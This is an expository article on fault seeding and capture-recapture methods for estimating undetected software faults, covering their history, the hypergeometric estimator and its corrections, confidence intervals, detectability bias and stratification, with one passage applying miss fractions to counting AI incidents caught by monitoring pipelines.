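# Estimating undetected failures by planting known faults

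## What is fault seeding, and what question does it answer?

Fault seeding is a technique for estimating how many defects a search has missed. Someone plants a known number of defects in a computer program, hides them from the testers, and counts how many they find. The fewer planted defects the testers find, the more real defects probably remain. The technique dates from the early 1970s.

Fault seeding addresses a problem in every search: what you find doesn't show how much you missed. If a tester works through a program for a month and finds 45 faults, the program may have had 46 faults and an excellent tester, or 500 and a poor one. Studying the 45 more closely won't show which. To find out, the tester needs some part of the search for which somebody already knows the right answer.

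Suppose a colleague planted 20 faults before the month began, and the tester finds 15 of them, along with the 45 real ones. The tester has then found three quarters of the planted faults. If the tester also found three quarters of the real faults, the program had 60 real faults to begin with, and 15 of them are still in it. If the tester had found only 5 of the 20 planted faults, the 45 real faults found would imply a total of 180, with 135 missed. Both estimates assume that the tester finds the same fraction of the real faults as of the planted ones.

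The arithmetic is simple, but the procedure needs care. The colleague must record exactly which faults were planted and where, and must not tell the tester how many there are or where they are. Afterwards, somebody has to remove the planted faults that the tester did not find (five in the first version of the example). *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a page of university course notes, repeats a warning from the standard guide to software engineering that inserting faults carries the obvious risk of leaving them there.

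### From radar screens to program bugs

The idea came to programming from air defence. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the Cold War network of radars and computers that the United States used to watch its airspace, showed its operators artificial signals to keep them alert. Gerald Weinberg described the practice, for surveillance systems in general, in his book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*. An operator might watch a screen for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for something as rare as an unidentified aircraft. Performance tests had shown that operators stayed properly alert only if artificial events sometimes appeared on the screen. Because the system generated these events itself, it could also score each operator.

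Weinberg wanted something similar for programmers, whose weakness, he thought, was overconfidence. A system would put random errors into the program under test and keep a hidden record of them. The programmer would then start work knowing that the program contained errors he had not put there. Weinberg called this "bebugging". Some accounts date his book to 1970, but the bibliographic entry in *RISE*, a series of posts on readings in software engineering, lists it as published by Van Nostrand Reinhold in New York in 1971.

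Weinberg remarked that the rate at which a programmer removes planted errors could serve as an estimate of the rate at which he is removing unknown ones, so bebugging was not solely the device for training and motivation that people often describe. His remark contains most of the inference needed to estimate how many errors remain in a program, though he did not go on to estimate that total. He also conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as an engineer can imitate an aircraft on a radar screen, and that concession has turned out to matter more than the rest of the proposal.

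In a 1972 internal memorandum, "On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs", Harlan Mills of IBM's Federal Systems Division proposed inserting errors into a program at random and using them to calibrate the testing. From that he would estimate how many "indigenous" errors were left, his word for errors that nobody had planted. Richards (1974) gives an early outside account in *Computer Software*, a technical report from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and grants that adding errors in an effort to remove them all may seem paradoxical.

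The Navy was buying ever larger programs for weapons and command systems, and contractors were delivering them full of errors. The total number of errors matters because several of the mathematical models that Richards surveys need the number still in a program to predict how often it will fail. Mills offered a way to get that number without watching the failure rate fall over months of testing.

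*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), which the Polytechnic Institute of New York prepared for the US Air Force, credits M. Hyman with a different idea. Two people debug the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists is used in place of planted faults. Both proposals descend from the wildlife census, in which a biologist catches some fish, tags them, puts them back, and counts how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. Hyman's version follows that procedure closely, with the first debugger doing the tagging. Mills's version is closer to stocking the lake with marked fish from elsewhere.

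### Faults, failures and incidents

Early authors mostly wrote "error" or "bug" and did not always separate a flaw in the program from the trouble it causes, but the distinction matters here. A **fault** is a defect in a system that can cause wrong behaviour, even if it never does. A **failure** is an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly. Richards defines a software failure in nearly the same way, as the software not responding as required to an input or a command.

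His account of how faults produce failures is still a good one. Each input sends the program along a particular path through its instructions. Because software does not wear out, a fault on that path does the same thing every time the program takes it. Failures look random only because inputs arrive in a more or less random order. One fault may therefore cause a thousand failures, or none in the life of the program. Several faults may also combine to cause a single failure, and a reported software failure may turn out to be a hardware problem or an operator's mistake.

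Richards also noticed that somebody has to recognise a failure before anyone can count it. Some failures will go undetected, he wrote, and in practice "a software failure is what an operator says is a failure". This is even more true of an **incident**, which is a failure that caused harm or could have, as counted by whoever keeps the record. Two organisations whose systems fail in identical ways can report quite different numbers of incidents because they set different thresholds for harm or one searches more thoroughly.

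One can plant a fault, by changing the program, or a failure, by adding a known example of bad behaviour to the records that someone will search. Either way, the purpose is to see whether the search finds the planted case, and a real case is one that nobody planted.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Cameron gives his students a problem in which a project team plants 100 faults. After 30 units of time, the testers have found 73 of them and 219 real faults. How many faults remain?

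The testers found 73% of the planted faults. If they also found 73% of the real ones, there were 300 real faults at the start and 81 are left. With the 27 planted faults they missed, the program still contains 108 faults.

The 73% estimates the search's **detection probability**, the chance that it finds a given fault. That chance varies from fault to fault, so the figure is an average, which people who work with classifiers call recall. Some uses of planted faults only need to measure how good the search is, without estimating how many real faults exist. In mutation testing, for instance, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and the share of altered copies that the tests catch measures how good the tests are.

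The **number of faults left**, 81 in the example, depends on the search and on how many faults the program had before it. If the same testers had found the same share of the faults in a program with 30 real faults, they would have left about 8.

The **miss fraction** is the share of real cases that the search does not find, or one minus their average detection probability. It is 27% for both programs, but the testers measured that figure only on the planted faults, so applying it to real ones is an inference.

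Mills wanted to know how many faults remained in a program. That number is finite, programmers can reduce it by removing faults one by one, and the decision to release the program depends on it. Someone counting AI incidents is dealing with failures that have already happened and can't be undone, and more will occur for as long as the system is in use. To correct the count, they need the miss fraction for failures, which is the share of failures missing from the record. If a company logs 40 incidents in a quarter and its miss fraction is 60%, the true figure is about 100; if the miss fraction is 20%, it is about 50.

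The fraction of faults that a search misses can't stand in for the fraction of failures it misses. Suppose a system has two faults, one that causes 990 failures a month and another that causes 10. A search that catches every failure from the first fault and none from the second misses half the faults but only 1% of the failures. A search that catches every failure from the second fault and none from the first also misses half the faults, but it misses 99% of the failures. Converting one fraction to the other requires knowing how often each fault causes a failure, including the faults that nobody has found.

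### The path from an AI failure to a counted incident

An **incident-detection pipeline** is the sequence of steps through which an AI failure becomes a counted incident. First, in *logging*, the operator stores some record of what the system received, produced and did. No later step can recover what the log leaves out. *Sampling* then selects only part of the log, since there is usually far too much to examine. In *automatic flagging*, a monitor (an automatic classifier, often a language model) reads the sampled records and marks the suspect ones. *Filtering* drops duplicates, low scores and likely false positives (records flagged although nothing was wrong) to leave a number that people can handle. In *human review*, somebody reads the remaining records and judges whether the system misbehaved. Finally, in *recording*, somebody decides that the failure meets the definition of an incident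 and enters it in the count.

A failure is counted only if it gets through all six steps. If each step passes 90% of the failures that reach it, 53% are counted and the miss fraction is 47%. An operator who examines a random tenth of the log loses nine tenths of the failures at that step, but knows this and can correct for it by multiplying by ten. Nobody chose the share of failures that the monitor scores too low or that a tired reviewer approves by mistake, and running the pipeline normally doesn't reveal it. An operator might want to plant known failures to estimate these losses.

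### The assumption underneath

The estimate assumes that the search finds planted faults as easily as real ones. W. Richards Adrion, Martha Branstad and John Cherniavsky wrote in the National Bureau of Standards' *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1981) that Mills's estimate obviously assumes the proportion of undetected errors is very likely the same for seeded and original errors.

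The early models assumed something stronger, that every remaining fault, planted or real, has the same chance of turning up next. The basic ratio can do without that. Some faults may be obvious and others nearly invisible, so long as the planted faults are on average as easy to find as the real ones. (A further condition is more mundane: the people who repair faults during the test must not add new ones as they go.)

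Even the weaker version is hard to ensure, because the person who plants the faults has to imitate faults that nobody has found. Richards called this a nontrivial problem because the nature of the indigenous errors is unknown, and he thought that much research would have to come first. He suggested keeping good records of past errors so that one could plant faults that resemble them. This is sensible, but such records contain only the faults that somebody found, which are likely to be the easier ones to find.

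*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 Air Force study, adopts what it calls the "rash assumption" that the process basically works, and then doubts that errors in real programs are equally detectable. Hard data were scarce, but the general impression was that any debugger would quickly find some errors while others were consistently hard to find. The reasons it lists include the type of instruction, the choice of test data, the debugger's technique and the error's position in the program, such as inside a loop or behind another error. If the difficulty lies in the errors themselves, the debugger can in effect find only the easier ones, and the estimate applies only to those.

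Planting 2,000 faults instead of 20 lets the tester measure very precisely how well the search finds planted faults. It adds no evidence about whether real faults are equally easy to find, so that evidence has to come from another source.

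## How is the number of undetected faults calculated, and how precise is it?

A tester who finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 45 real ones can estimate by simple proportion that there were 60 real faults. It is harder to calculate how far off that estimate might be through chance alone, which requires a probability model. The usual model represents faults as coloured balls drawn from an urn and assumes that all the remaining faults are equally easy to find. The results below hold only to the extent that this assumption is true.

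### Drawing balls from an urn

The faults in a program can be modelled as N balls in an urn, where S red balls represent the planted faults and the other N − S, which are white, represent the real ones. A tester who finds n faults in all is like someone who draws n balls at random without replacement, k of which are red. The tester knows S, n and k, and wants to estimate N.

Suppose for a moment that N were known. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible draws, all equally likely. A draw with exactly k red balls takes k of the S red ones and n − k of the N − S white ones, so its probability is

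P(k) = C(S, k) × C(N − S, n − k) / C(N, n).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Its average is nS/N, so the draw contains, on average, the same proportion of red balls as the urn. Setting the two proportions equal, k/n = S/N, gives the estimate N = nS/k. This total includes the planted faults, so the tester subtracts S to estimate the number of real ones. The result, nS/k − S, equals (n − k)/(k/S), the number of real faults found divided by the share of planted faults found, and so agrees with the earlier proportion.

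*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example in which a program has 80 real faults and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 of the 100. That is a quarter of the faults, so the tester should find about 5 of the 20 planted ones. If the tester finds 5, the estimated total is 25 × 20 / 5 = 100, which is correct. If 4 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 125, and if 6 are, it is 83. The table also gives the probability of each result, calculated with the formula above, and the number of real faults the tester would estimate are still in the program.

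| Planted faults among the 25 found | Probability | Estimated total | Estimated real faults | Estimated real faults left | Real faults actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 167 | 147 | 125 | 58 |
| 4 | 20% | 125 | 105 | 84 | 59 |
| 5 | 23% | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 19% | 83 | 63 | 44 | 61 |
| 7 | 11% | 71 | 51 | 33 | 62 |

In nearly two searches out of five, the number of planted faults found is outside the range from 4 to 6, so the estimate is below 83 or above 125. The tester also can't get an estimate between 83 and 100, because the number of planted faults found must be a whole number. The Air Force study calls this "integer error", and it shrinks as the numbers grow. If there are 10,000 faults in all, 1,000 of them planted, and the tester finds 1,000 of the total, then finding 99 planted faults instead of 100 raises the estimate only from 10,000 to 10,101.

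### The most likely total

Equal proportions are a reasonable guess, but the same answer follows from a general principle of statistics, maximum likelihood: choose the N under which the observed result would have been most probable. Let L(N) be the probability of the observed k when the total is N, and compare each total with the one just below it. Nearly all the factorials cancel, leaving

L(N) / L(N − 1) = (N − S)(N − n) / [N(N − S − n + k)].

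Multiplying out the brackets shows that this ratio is greater than one when N is below nS/k, and less than one when N is above it. The likelihood therefore rises until N reaches nS/k and falls from there on. The best estimate is nS/k, rounded down. (If nS/k is a whole number, it ties with the number just below it, so in the example 99 is exactly as likely as 100.)

Padberg's *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Hypergeometric Software Reliability Model* (2002) uses this ratio for any number of successive tests, and the formula above is its two-sample case. The paper deals with the later hypergeometric growth models of Tohma and colleagues, which estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between successive tests, without planting any. *Analysis of Hypergeometric Distribution Software Reliability Model*, by Dohi, Wakana and colleagues, recounts the history of these models.

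Padberg also considers searches that find none or all of the planted faults. If the search finds none, the likelihood of that result keeps rising as N grows, so there is no best estimate. The Air Force study replaces the zero with one half, which gives an estimate of 2nS, but describes this choice as arbitrary. If the search finds every planted fault, the best estimate of N is n, the number already found, which would mean that no faults remain.

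### Why the estimate runs high, and the correction

In the table, finding one planted fault too few adds 25 to the estimated total, while finding one too many subtracts only 17. Because k is in the denominator, these errors don't cancel, and the estimate is biased upward, meaning it is too high on average. In the example, the average estimate, weighting each possible result by its probability, is about 119 when the true total is 100 (using the one-half rule when the tester finds no planted faults).

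A small change removes nearly all of it:

N = (n + 1)(S + 1) / (k + 1) − 1.

The study took this version from a 1951 paper by D. G. Chapman on sampling animal populations. The added ones keep the average estimate close to N. Multiplying P(k) by (n + 1)(S + 1)/(k + 1) gives exactly N + 1 times the probability of drawing k + 1 red balls in n + 1 draws from an urn with one extra red ball. Summed over all values of k, the probabilities for the larger urn fall just short of one, because the sum leaves out the small chance of drawing no red balls. The average is therefore slightly under N + 1, and subtracting one leaves almost exactly N. In the example, the corrected estimate averages 99.9.

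In a single search, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the plain one. With 5 planted faults found, the plain formula gives exactly 100 and the corrected one gives 90. The corrected estimate is usually a little low, but a few unlucky searches bring the average back up. For example, a search that finds only one planted fault gives a corrected estimate of 272.

The correction improves accuracy only modestly. In another of the study's examples, with 270 faults in all, 60 of them planted and 60 found, it lowers the average estimate from 284 to 270, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only falls from about 67 to 60. The study recommends the corrected formula when the total is above about 50. For smaller totals, the plain formula has more bias but a smaller typical error, so the choice depends on which of the two matters more.

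### How wide are the intervals?

Most of the error is scatter, which is best reported as an interval. The study's interval includes every total N that would make the observed result unsurprising. For a 90% interval, this means every N for which the observed k is within 1.645 standard deviations of nS/N, the number expected for that N.

Suppose a program has 25 planted faults and a tester finds 25 faults, 4 of them planted. The arithmetic is the same when two debuggers each find 25 faults, with 4 in common. The plain estimate is 156 faults in all, and the corrected one is 134. The 90% interval is 88 to 328, and even the 50% interval is 121 to 209. Subtracting the 25 planted faults and the 21 real ones already found from the 90% interval leaves between 42 and 282 real faults undetected. That range seems too wide to support a decision to release the program. If 7 of the 25 faults found had been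 planted, the plain estimate would have been 89 and the 90% interval 62 to 148, which is better but still wide.

These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the method assumes that k follows a normal (bell-curve) distribution, which poorly describes a count as small as 4. Hypergeometric probabilities, with 5% allowed at each end, give an interval of about 83 to 426 for 4 in common. The upper limit, which a cautious person would care about most, is nearly 100 higher. Researchers are still working on better intervals. *A new approach to precise interval estimation for the parameters of the hypergeometric distribution* (Schilling and Stanley, 2020) proposes a method that covers both the population size and the number of marked cases in it.

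Repeating the search makes the estimate more precise. Suppose three independent searches have overlaps of 4, 11 and 6, which average 7. The study's 90% interval is then 70 to 120, compared with 62 to 148 for a single search with an overlap of 7. Each debugger will also find some faults that the others miss, so the extra debugging isn't wasted.

### How many faults to plant

Precision depends mostly on how many planted faults the search finds, and much less on how many someone planted. As a fraction of N, the typical error of the estimated total is roughly

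√[(1 − n/N)(1 − S/N) / (nS/N)],

where nS/N is the expected number of planted faults found. When the search covers only a small part of a large population, the top line is close to one. Finding 25 planted faults then gives an error of about 20%, and halving that means finding 100.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives a procedure for choosing how many faults to plant and how many to find. It starts with a rough guess at the total number of faults, N, based on the program's length, the debugging already done and experience with similar programs. If the guess is 150, including planted faults, and an error of 30 either way is acceptable, the study's curves call for about 13 planted faults among those found. The number found (n) times the number planted (S) should therefore be about 2,000. Planting 45 faults and searching until 45 of either kind have been found would be enough,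 as would planting 40 and finding 50. Although N is the quantity being estimated, a rough guess is good enough for planning because the error changes slowly with N.

The tester cares about the real faults, though, and subtracting the planted ones leaves the same absolute error on a smaller number. If R is the number of real faults and p is the share of all faults that the search finds, the formula above becomes, for the error as a fraction of R,

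√[((1 − p) / p) × (1/S + 1/R)].

Consider a program with 80 real faults and a target typical error of 20%. If the search finds three quarters of the faults, planting about 9 is enough, although the approximation is rough for numbers that small. If the search finds half, it takes about 36 planted faults. If it finds a quarter, it takes about 1,200, which is impractical. The number rises so sharply because planting more faults does not reduce the 1/R term, which comes from chance variation in how many real faults the search finds. When the search is weak and there are few real faults, it is better to search harder before planting more.

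### Mills's second procedure

If a tester plants one fault and finds it, the usual proportion implies that the tester has also found 100% of the real faults, which is absurd. *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*, a page from the software-testing company QATestLab, gives this problem as the reason Mills added a second procedure, which tests a claim about the number of real faults rather than estimating that number.

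To test the claim that the program contains at most A real faults, the tester plants S faults and searches until all S are found. If the tester also finds more than A real faults during the search, the claim is false. Otherwise, the tester accepts the claim with a confidence of S/(S + A + 1).

Suppose the claim that the program has at most A real faults is false by one, so that it has A + 1 real faults and S + A + 1 faults altogether. The tester finds them in random order and stops at the last planted one. The test misses the false claim only if at least one real fault is still undiscovered at that point, which happens exactly when the last fault in the whole order is real. Every fault is equally likely to be last, so the test misses the false claim with probability (A + 1)/(S + A + 1) and exposes it with probability S/(S + A + 1). If the program has more real faults, the test misses the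 false claim only if two or more of them come after the last planted one. That is less likely, so the formula describes the worst case.

For the claim that a program has no real faults, planting and finding 1 fault gives 50% confidence, 4 give 80%, 9 give 90% and 19 give 95%. In QATestLab's other example, the claim is that there are at most 3 real faults, and 6 planted faults give 60% confidence. The tester would have to plant 76 to reach 95% for that claim.

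This percentage is the probability that the test would expose the claim if it were false. People can easily misread it as the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a company has 100 programs, each with exactly one real fault. It plants 4 faults in each program and tests the claim that the program has no real ones. The claim will survive in about 20 of the programs, even though it is false in all of them. To calculate how likely a program that passes is to be clean, the company would also need to know how many of its programs were clean to begin with.

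The procedure also requires a lot of testing. If the tester finds faults in random order, an average of S/(S + 1) of the real faults come before the last planted one. With 19 planted faults, the tester therefore has to find an average of 95% of the real faults before the test can end. QATestLab objects that finding every planted fault may take a long time or never happen. In the urn model, the tester always finds them all eventually, but a real program may contain a planted fault that no test reaches.

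### What Duran and Wiorkowski put right

Mills's percentage applies to a single claim and a single stopping rule, and it does not provide an estimate of the total or an interval around one. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981), a two-page note, shows how to obtain correct confidence limits and maximum-likelihood estimates from the results of Mills's method, for both fixed-sample-size and sequential testing.

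In the urn model, a fixed-size test ends when the tester has found a predetermined number of faults, and how many of those are planted is random. A sequential test continues until the tester has found a chosen number of planted faults, so the number of real faults found along the way is random. Mills's second procedure is a sequential test that continues until the tester has found every planted fault.

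If one tester plans to stop after n finds and another plans to stop at the kth planted fault, they could end up with identical lists of faults. Their best estimates of the total, N, would then be the same. The probability of the result is hypergeometric under the first plan, and under the second it is the same probability multiplied by k/n. Since k/n does not involve N, the same total maximises both probabilities. Their confidence intervals would differ because confidence limits also depend on the other results that could have happened, which are different under the two plans.

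The tester in the earlier example finds 25 faults, 4 of them planted, in a program with 25 planted faults. If the tester planned to stop after finding 25 faults, the 90% interval is about 83 to 426. If the tester planned to stop at the fourth planted fault, which was the 25th find, the interval is about 93 to 426. Under the second plan, the last find had to be a planted fault, so the first 24 contained only 3, which is slightly stronger evidence against a small total. Someone who records the counts but not the stopping rule can't tell which interval is correct.

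### Estimating only the miss fraction

Much of this difficulty comes from trying to estimate N. Correcting a count of failures requires only the miss fraction, which is easier to estimate. An investigator plants S cases, counts the k that the search finds, and estimates the detection probability as k/S. If the search finds each planted case with the same probability p, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another, then k follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in S tosses of a weighted coin, regardless of the number of real cases.

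If a search finds 30 of 40 planted cases, the estimated detection probability is 75% and the miss fraction is 25%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, explains how to put an exact interval around such a proportion, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit of the 95% interval is 58.8%, the detection probability at which a search would find 30 or more of the 40 cases only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 87.3%, the probability at which it would find 30 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The spreadsheet formulas for the two limits are BETAINV(0.025, 30, 11) and BETAINV(0.975, 31, 10).

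The miss fraction for planted cases is therefore between 13% and 41%. That range is wide for a test most people would consider respectable, and it adds uncertainty to any incident count corrected with it. With ten times as many planted cases and the same success rate, 300 found out of 400, the range narrows to about 21% to 30%.

"Exact" here means that the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The rate is usually higher than 95%, which makes the interval a little wider than necessary. Shorter intervals exist, but their rate can be above or below 95%. Scholz prefers the cautious version because he studies rare events such as accidents and undesirable defects.

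The coin-tossing model also assumes that each of the 40 planted faults is found or missed independently of the others. If someone plants 40 near-copies of one case, the search will probably find nearly all of them or nearly none, and the interval will be far too narrow.

### When the search finds all or none

If a search finds none of S planted cases, its estimated detection probability is zero, but the true probability may be higher. The 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/S), which is close to 3/S when S is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 40 planted cases, the exact limit is 7.2%.

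By the same calculation, if the search finds all 40 planted cases, its miss fraction for planted cases could still be as high as 7.2%. People sometimes allow for this by assuming that the search would have missed the next case, which gives a miss fraction of 1/(S + 1) for S planted cases, or 2.4% for 40. Scholz points out that this limit is much weaker than it looks, with a confidence of only about 63%.

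Under the urn model, real faults may remain even when the estimate is zero. Suppose a tester finds all 20 planted faults and 60 real ones. The maximum-likelihood estimate is that no real faults are left. But if the program had started with 71 real faults, the tester would still have had about a 5% chance of finding all the planted ones among the first 80 faults found. So at 95% confidence, up to 11 real faults could remain.

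Showing that a miss fraction is very small takes many planted cases. If the search finds every planted case, it takes about 300 cases to put the 95% limit at 1%, and about 3,000 to put it at 0.1%. If the search misses one case out of 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

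## What happens if planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones?

Suppose a program has 100 real faults, and a search finds 40 of them and 80% of the planted ones. The tester doesn't know the total number of real faults and assumes the search found 80% of those too. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 50 real faults, so the tester reports that 10 are left, although 60 actually are.

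To derive the error in general, let R be the number of real faults, and let p_real and p_planted be the average detection probabilities of the real and planted faults. The search finds about R × p_real real faults. The tester divides this by the share of planted faults found, which is about p_planted. As the numbers grow and chance matters less, the estimated number of real faults settles on

R × p_real / p_planted.

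The fraction p_real / p_planted is the **detectability ratio**, and the estimate is the true number of faults multiplied by this ratio. In the example the ratio is 0.5, so the tester estimates half the true number. The estimate is too low when real faults are harder to find than planted ones (a ratio below one) and too high when they are easier to find.

The relative error is larger for the number of faults left than for the total. In the example, both estimates are 50 too low, because the 40 faults already found are included in both the estimated and the true total. That makes the estimated total too low by a factor of two and the estimated number left too low by a factor of six. If the ratio stays at 0.5, the relative error in the number left grows as the search finds more of the planted faults. When it finds 99% of them and the same 40 real faults, the estimate is that less than one real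 fault is left, but about 41 are.

Finding a high share of the planted faults limits how far the estimate can be too high, but not how far it can be too low. A search can't find more than 100% of the real faults, so the ratio of the estimated number of real faults to the true number can't exceed 1/p_planted, which is 1.25 for a search that finds 80% of the planted faults. The estimate can be too low by any factor because there is no limit to how hard real faults can be to find.

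### More planted faults, same error

If the tester plants 5 faults and finds 4, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability runs from 28% to 99.5%. With 40 real faults found, this puts the total number of real faults between 40 and 141, counting only the uncertainty about the planted faults. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it includes the true total of 100. The range narrows to 42 to 71 if the tester finds 16 of 20 planted faults, and to 49 to 51 if the tester finds 1,600 of 2,000. Planting more faults makes the estimate more precise, but both of the narrower ranges exclude the true total.

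Statisticians who count fish have the same problem because they use the same proportion, which they call the Petersen estimator. Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, warns that confidence intervals cover only uncertainty from sampling, not uncertainty from failed assumptions.

Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated the effect for a tester who removes each fault as soon as it appears. Their program had 400 real faults, each of which caused failures at half the rate of a planted one, but the analysis assumed equal rates. When the tester stopped after finding half the planted faults, the estimates of the number of real faults averaged 238, with a standard deviation of 32, and only 2% of the 95% intervals contained 400. When the tester continued until 90% of the planted faults were found, the average rose to 304, the standard deviation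 fell to 14, and practically none of the intervals contained the true number.

The average rose because the estimate depends on the ratio of detection probabilities, which differs from the ratio of failure rates. If a fault is detected at a constant rate, its chance of staying undetected falls exponentially with time. When a search has missed 50% of the planted faults, it has missed √0.5, or 71%, of real faults that fail half as often. It has therefore found 29% of the real faults and 50% of the planted ones, a detectability ratio of 0.59, which predicts an estimate of about 234. When it has missed 10% of the planted faults, it has missed √0.1, or 32%, of the real ones, so the ratio is 0.76 and the predicted estimate is 304. Both predictions are close to the simulated averages.

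So the detectability ratio depends on both the faults and the length of the search. A longer search helps if every real fault will eventually cause a failure that the tester notices, but in the simulation the intervals shrank faster than the bias. If the tests never reach some real faults, running them longer won't bring the ratio to one.

### Easy, medium and hard faults

Real faults can vary widely in difficulty without biasing the estimate, provided the planted faults vary in the same way. Suppose 60% of the real faults are easy to find, 30% are medium and 10% are hard. Their average detection probability is 0.6 times that of an easy fault, plus 0.3 times that of a medium one, plus 0.1 times that of a hard one. If the planted faults come in the same proportions, and each is as easy to find as a real fault of its class, their average is the same, so the detectability ratio is one whatever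 the three probabilities are.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example of a program with 2,000 faults, including the marked ones. The tester finds 40% of the easy faults, 17% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The table shows the results for two sets of marked faults, one with too many easy faults and one with the right proportions.

| Class | Faults in program | Found by tester | Skewed set: marked | Skewed set: found | Proportional set: marked | Proportional set: found |
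|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 480 | 400 | 160 | 60 | 24 |
| Medium | 600 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Hard | 200 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 580 | 500 | 170 | 100 | 29 |

Easy faults make up 80% of the skewed set but only 60% of the program. The tester finds 34% of that set and 29% of the program's faults. Pooling the classes, or using only the totals, gives an estimate of 580 × 500 / 170, or about 1,706 faults, nearly 300 too few. With the proportional set, pooling gives 580 × 100 / 29, or exactly 2,000. The proportional set does better with only a fifth as many faults because its mix matches the program's.

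Every count in the table equals its expected value. Chance would shift both estimates. Over many searches those shifts would roughly cancel, but the shortfall in the skewed set would remain.

Fisheries statistics has a more general version of the rule. According to Schwarz's *Testing for Pooled Petersen*, the pooled estimate is unbiased if fish in every group are equally likely to carry a tag, or if the second catch takes every group at the same rate. Planting the wrong mix of fault classes therefore does no harm if the search finds every class equally well, but that condition fails when some classes are easier to find than others.

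Richards's suggestion of copying past faults gives the wrong mix, because easy faults are overrepresented in the records. Suppose half of all real faults are easy, with an 80% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If past searches had the same detection rates, they will have found eight easy faults for every hard one, so 89% of recorded faults will be easy. If the tester plants faults in that proportion, the search will find 72% of them but only 45% of the real ones. The detectability ratio is then 0.62, and the tester will estimate that a program with 100 real faults has 62.

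Schwarz derives the same bias for fish. If a fraction a of the population is easy to catch, and the rest are b times as catchable on both occasions, the estimate tends to the true number multiplied by

[a + b(1 − a)]² / [a + b²(1 − a)].

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.125, this again comes to 0.62. The results agree because planting copies of faults found in the past is much like tagging the fish that swim into the net. If b is zero, the formula reduces to a, and the estimate leaves out the uncatchable part of the population altogether.

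### Separate estimates and reweighting

A tester can correct for a wrong mix by estimating each class separately and adding the results. The skewed set gives 480 × 400 / 160 = 1,200 easy faults and 100 × 60 / 10 = 600 medium ones, both correct. The mix of planted faults no longer matters, and the tester doesn't need to know the mix of real ones. But the tester must be able to assign every fault to its class on sight, and must find enough planted faults in each class. The medium estimate rests on only 10 planted faults found, and if the tester had happened to find 12, the estimate would have been 500.

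A class must also contain faults that are about equally hard to find, or the original problem will reappear inside it. Grouping faults by type, the obvious choice because a tester can see the type, does not ensure this. In an experiment with Pascal programs, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* found that errors of the same type were not equally hard to locate. Testers could also group faults by time or place. *The stratified Petersen estimator with a known number of unread tags* (1999), a paper on counting salmon, notes that capture rates often vary with when or where people catch the fish, and that dividing the data accordingly reduces the bias.

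The other remedy is to reweight the planted faults so that each class counts in proportion to its share of the program. In the skewed set, the tester finds 160 of 400 easy faults, 10 of 60 medium ones and none of 40 hard ones. If the program's mix is 60%, 30% and 10%, the reweighted detection probability is

0.6 × 160/400 + 0.3 × 10/60 + 0.1 × 0/40 = 0.29.

Dividing the 580 faults found by 0.29 gives 2,000. Reweighting corrects for a badly chosen set of planted faults without planting more, but the tester must already know the mix of real faults. Planting in the right proportions from the start requires the same knowledge.

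The 1977 Air Force study also uses a known mix of fault classes to estimate the total from one class. If there are 1,200 easy faults and they make up 60% of all faults, the program has 2,000 faults. This method magnifies errors. With slightly unlucky counts in the study's example, the estimated total is 2,133 from the easy class and 1,667 from the medium class. An error in the assumed mix also affects the total. If the 1,200 easy faults are really 50% of all faults, the total is 2,400.

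Neither remedy can estimate the number of hard faults from the search. The tester has found none of the hard faults, planted or real, so the separate estimate for that class is zero divided by zero. The study records it as "no estimate". The other two classes add up to 1,800.

With the hard class included, reweighting gave the right answer only because somebody supplied the figure of 10%. A tester who works out the mix from the search will count two thirds of the faults as easy, one third as medium and none as hard, and will again estimate 1,800. If the program had 2,000 hard faults instead of 200, the search would have produced the same data and led to the same estimate.

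The study suggests estimating the easier classes first, continuing to debug, and testing again once hard faults start to appear, which works only if they do appear. The tester is in a much better position when the search finds some hard planted faults but no hard real ones. If the search can find half of the hard planted faults, and the hard real ones are no harder to find, there are probably at most 4 hard real faults. With 5, the search would miss them all only about 3% of the time.

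### When planted and real faults interfere

So far, we have assumed that each fault has its own chance of detection, unaffected by the others. But planting a fault can change whether the tester finds a real one, an effect called *interference*.

A planted fault may hide a real one by crashing the program before the tests reach the real fault, so the tester finds fewer real faults than usual. A real fault can hide a planted one in the same way, which makes the search look weaker than it is and raises the estimate. A planted fault may also trigger a real one by sending the program down a path it rarely takes or passing on a value that later instructions can't handle. The tester then credits the search with a real fault it would normally have missed.

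A planted fault can repair a real one. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988) lists the faults in several radar-tracking programs written for a NASA study. One was a "less than" where the programmer should have written "less than or equal to". Anyone who tried to plant a fault there by changing one to the other would have corrected the program. Because the planted fault would cause no failures, the tester could never find it and would count it as a miss. The real fault would also disappear during the test and return when the planted one was removed.

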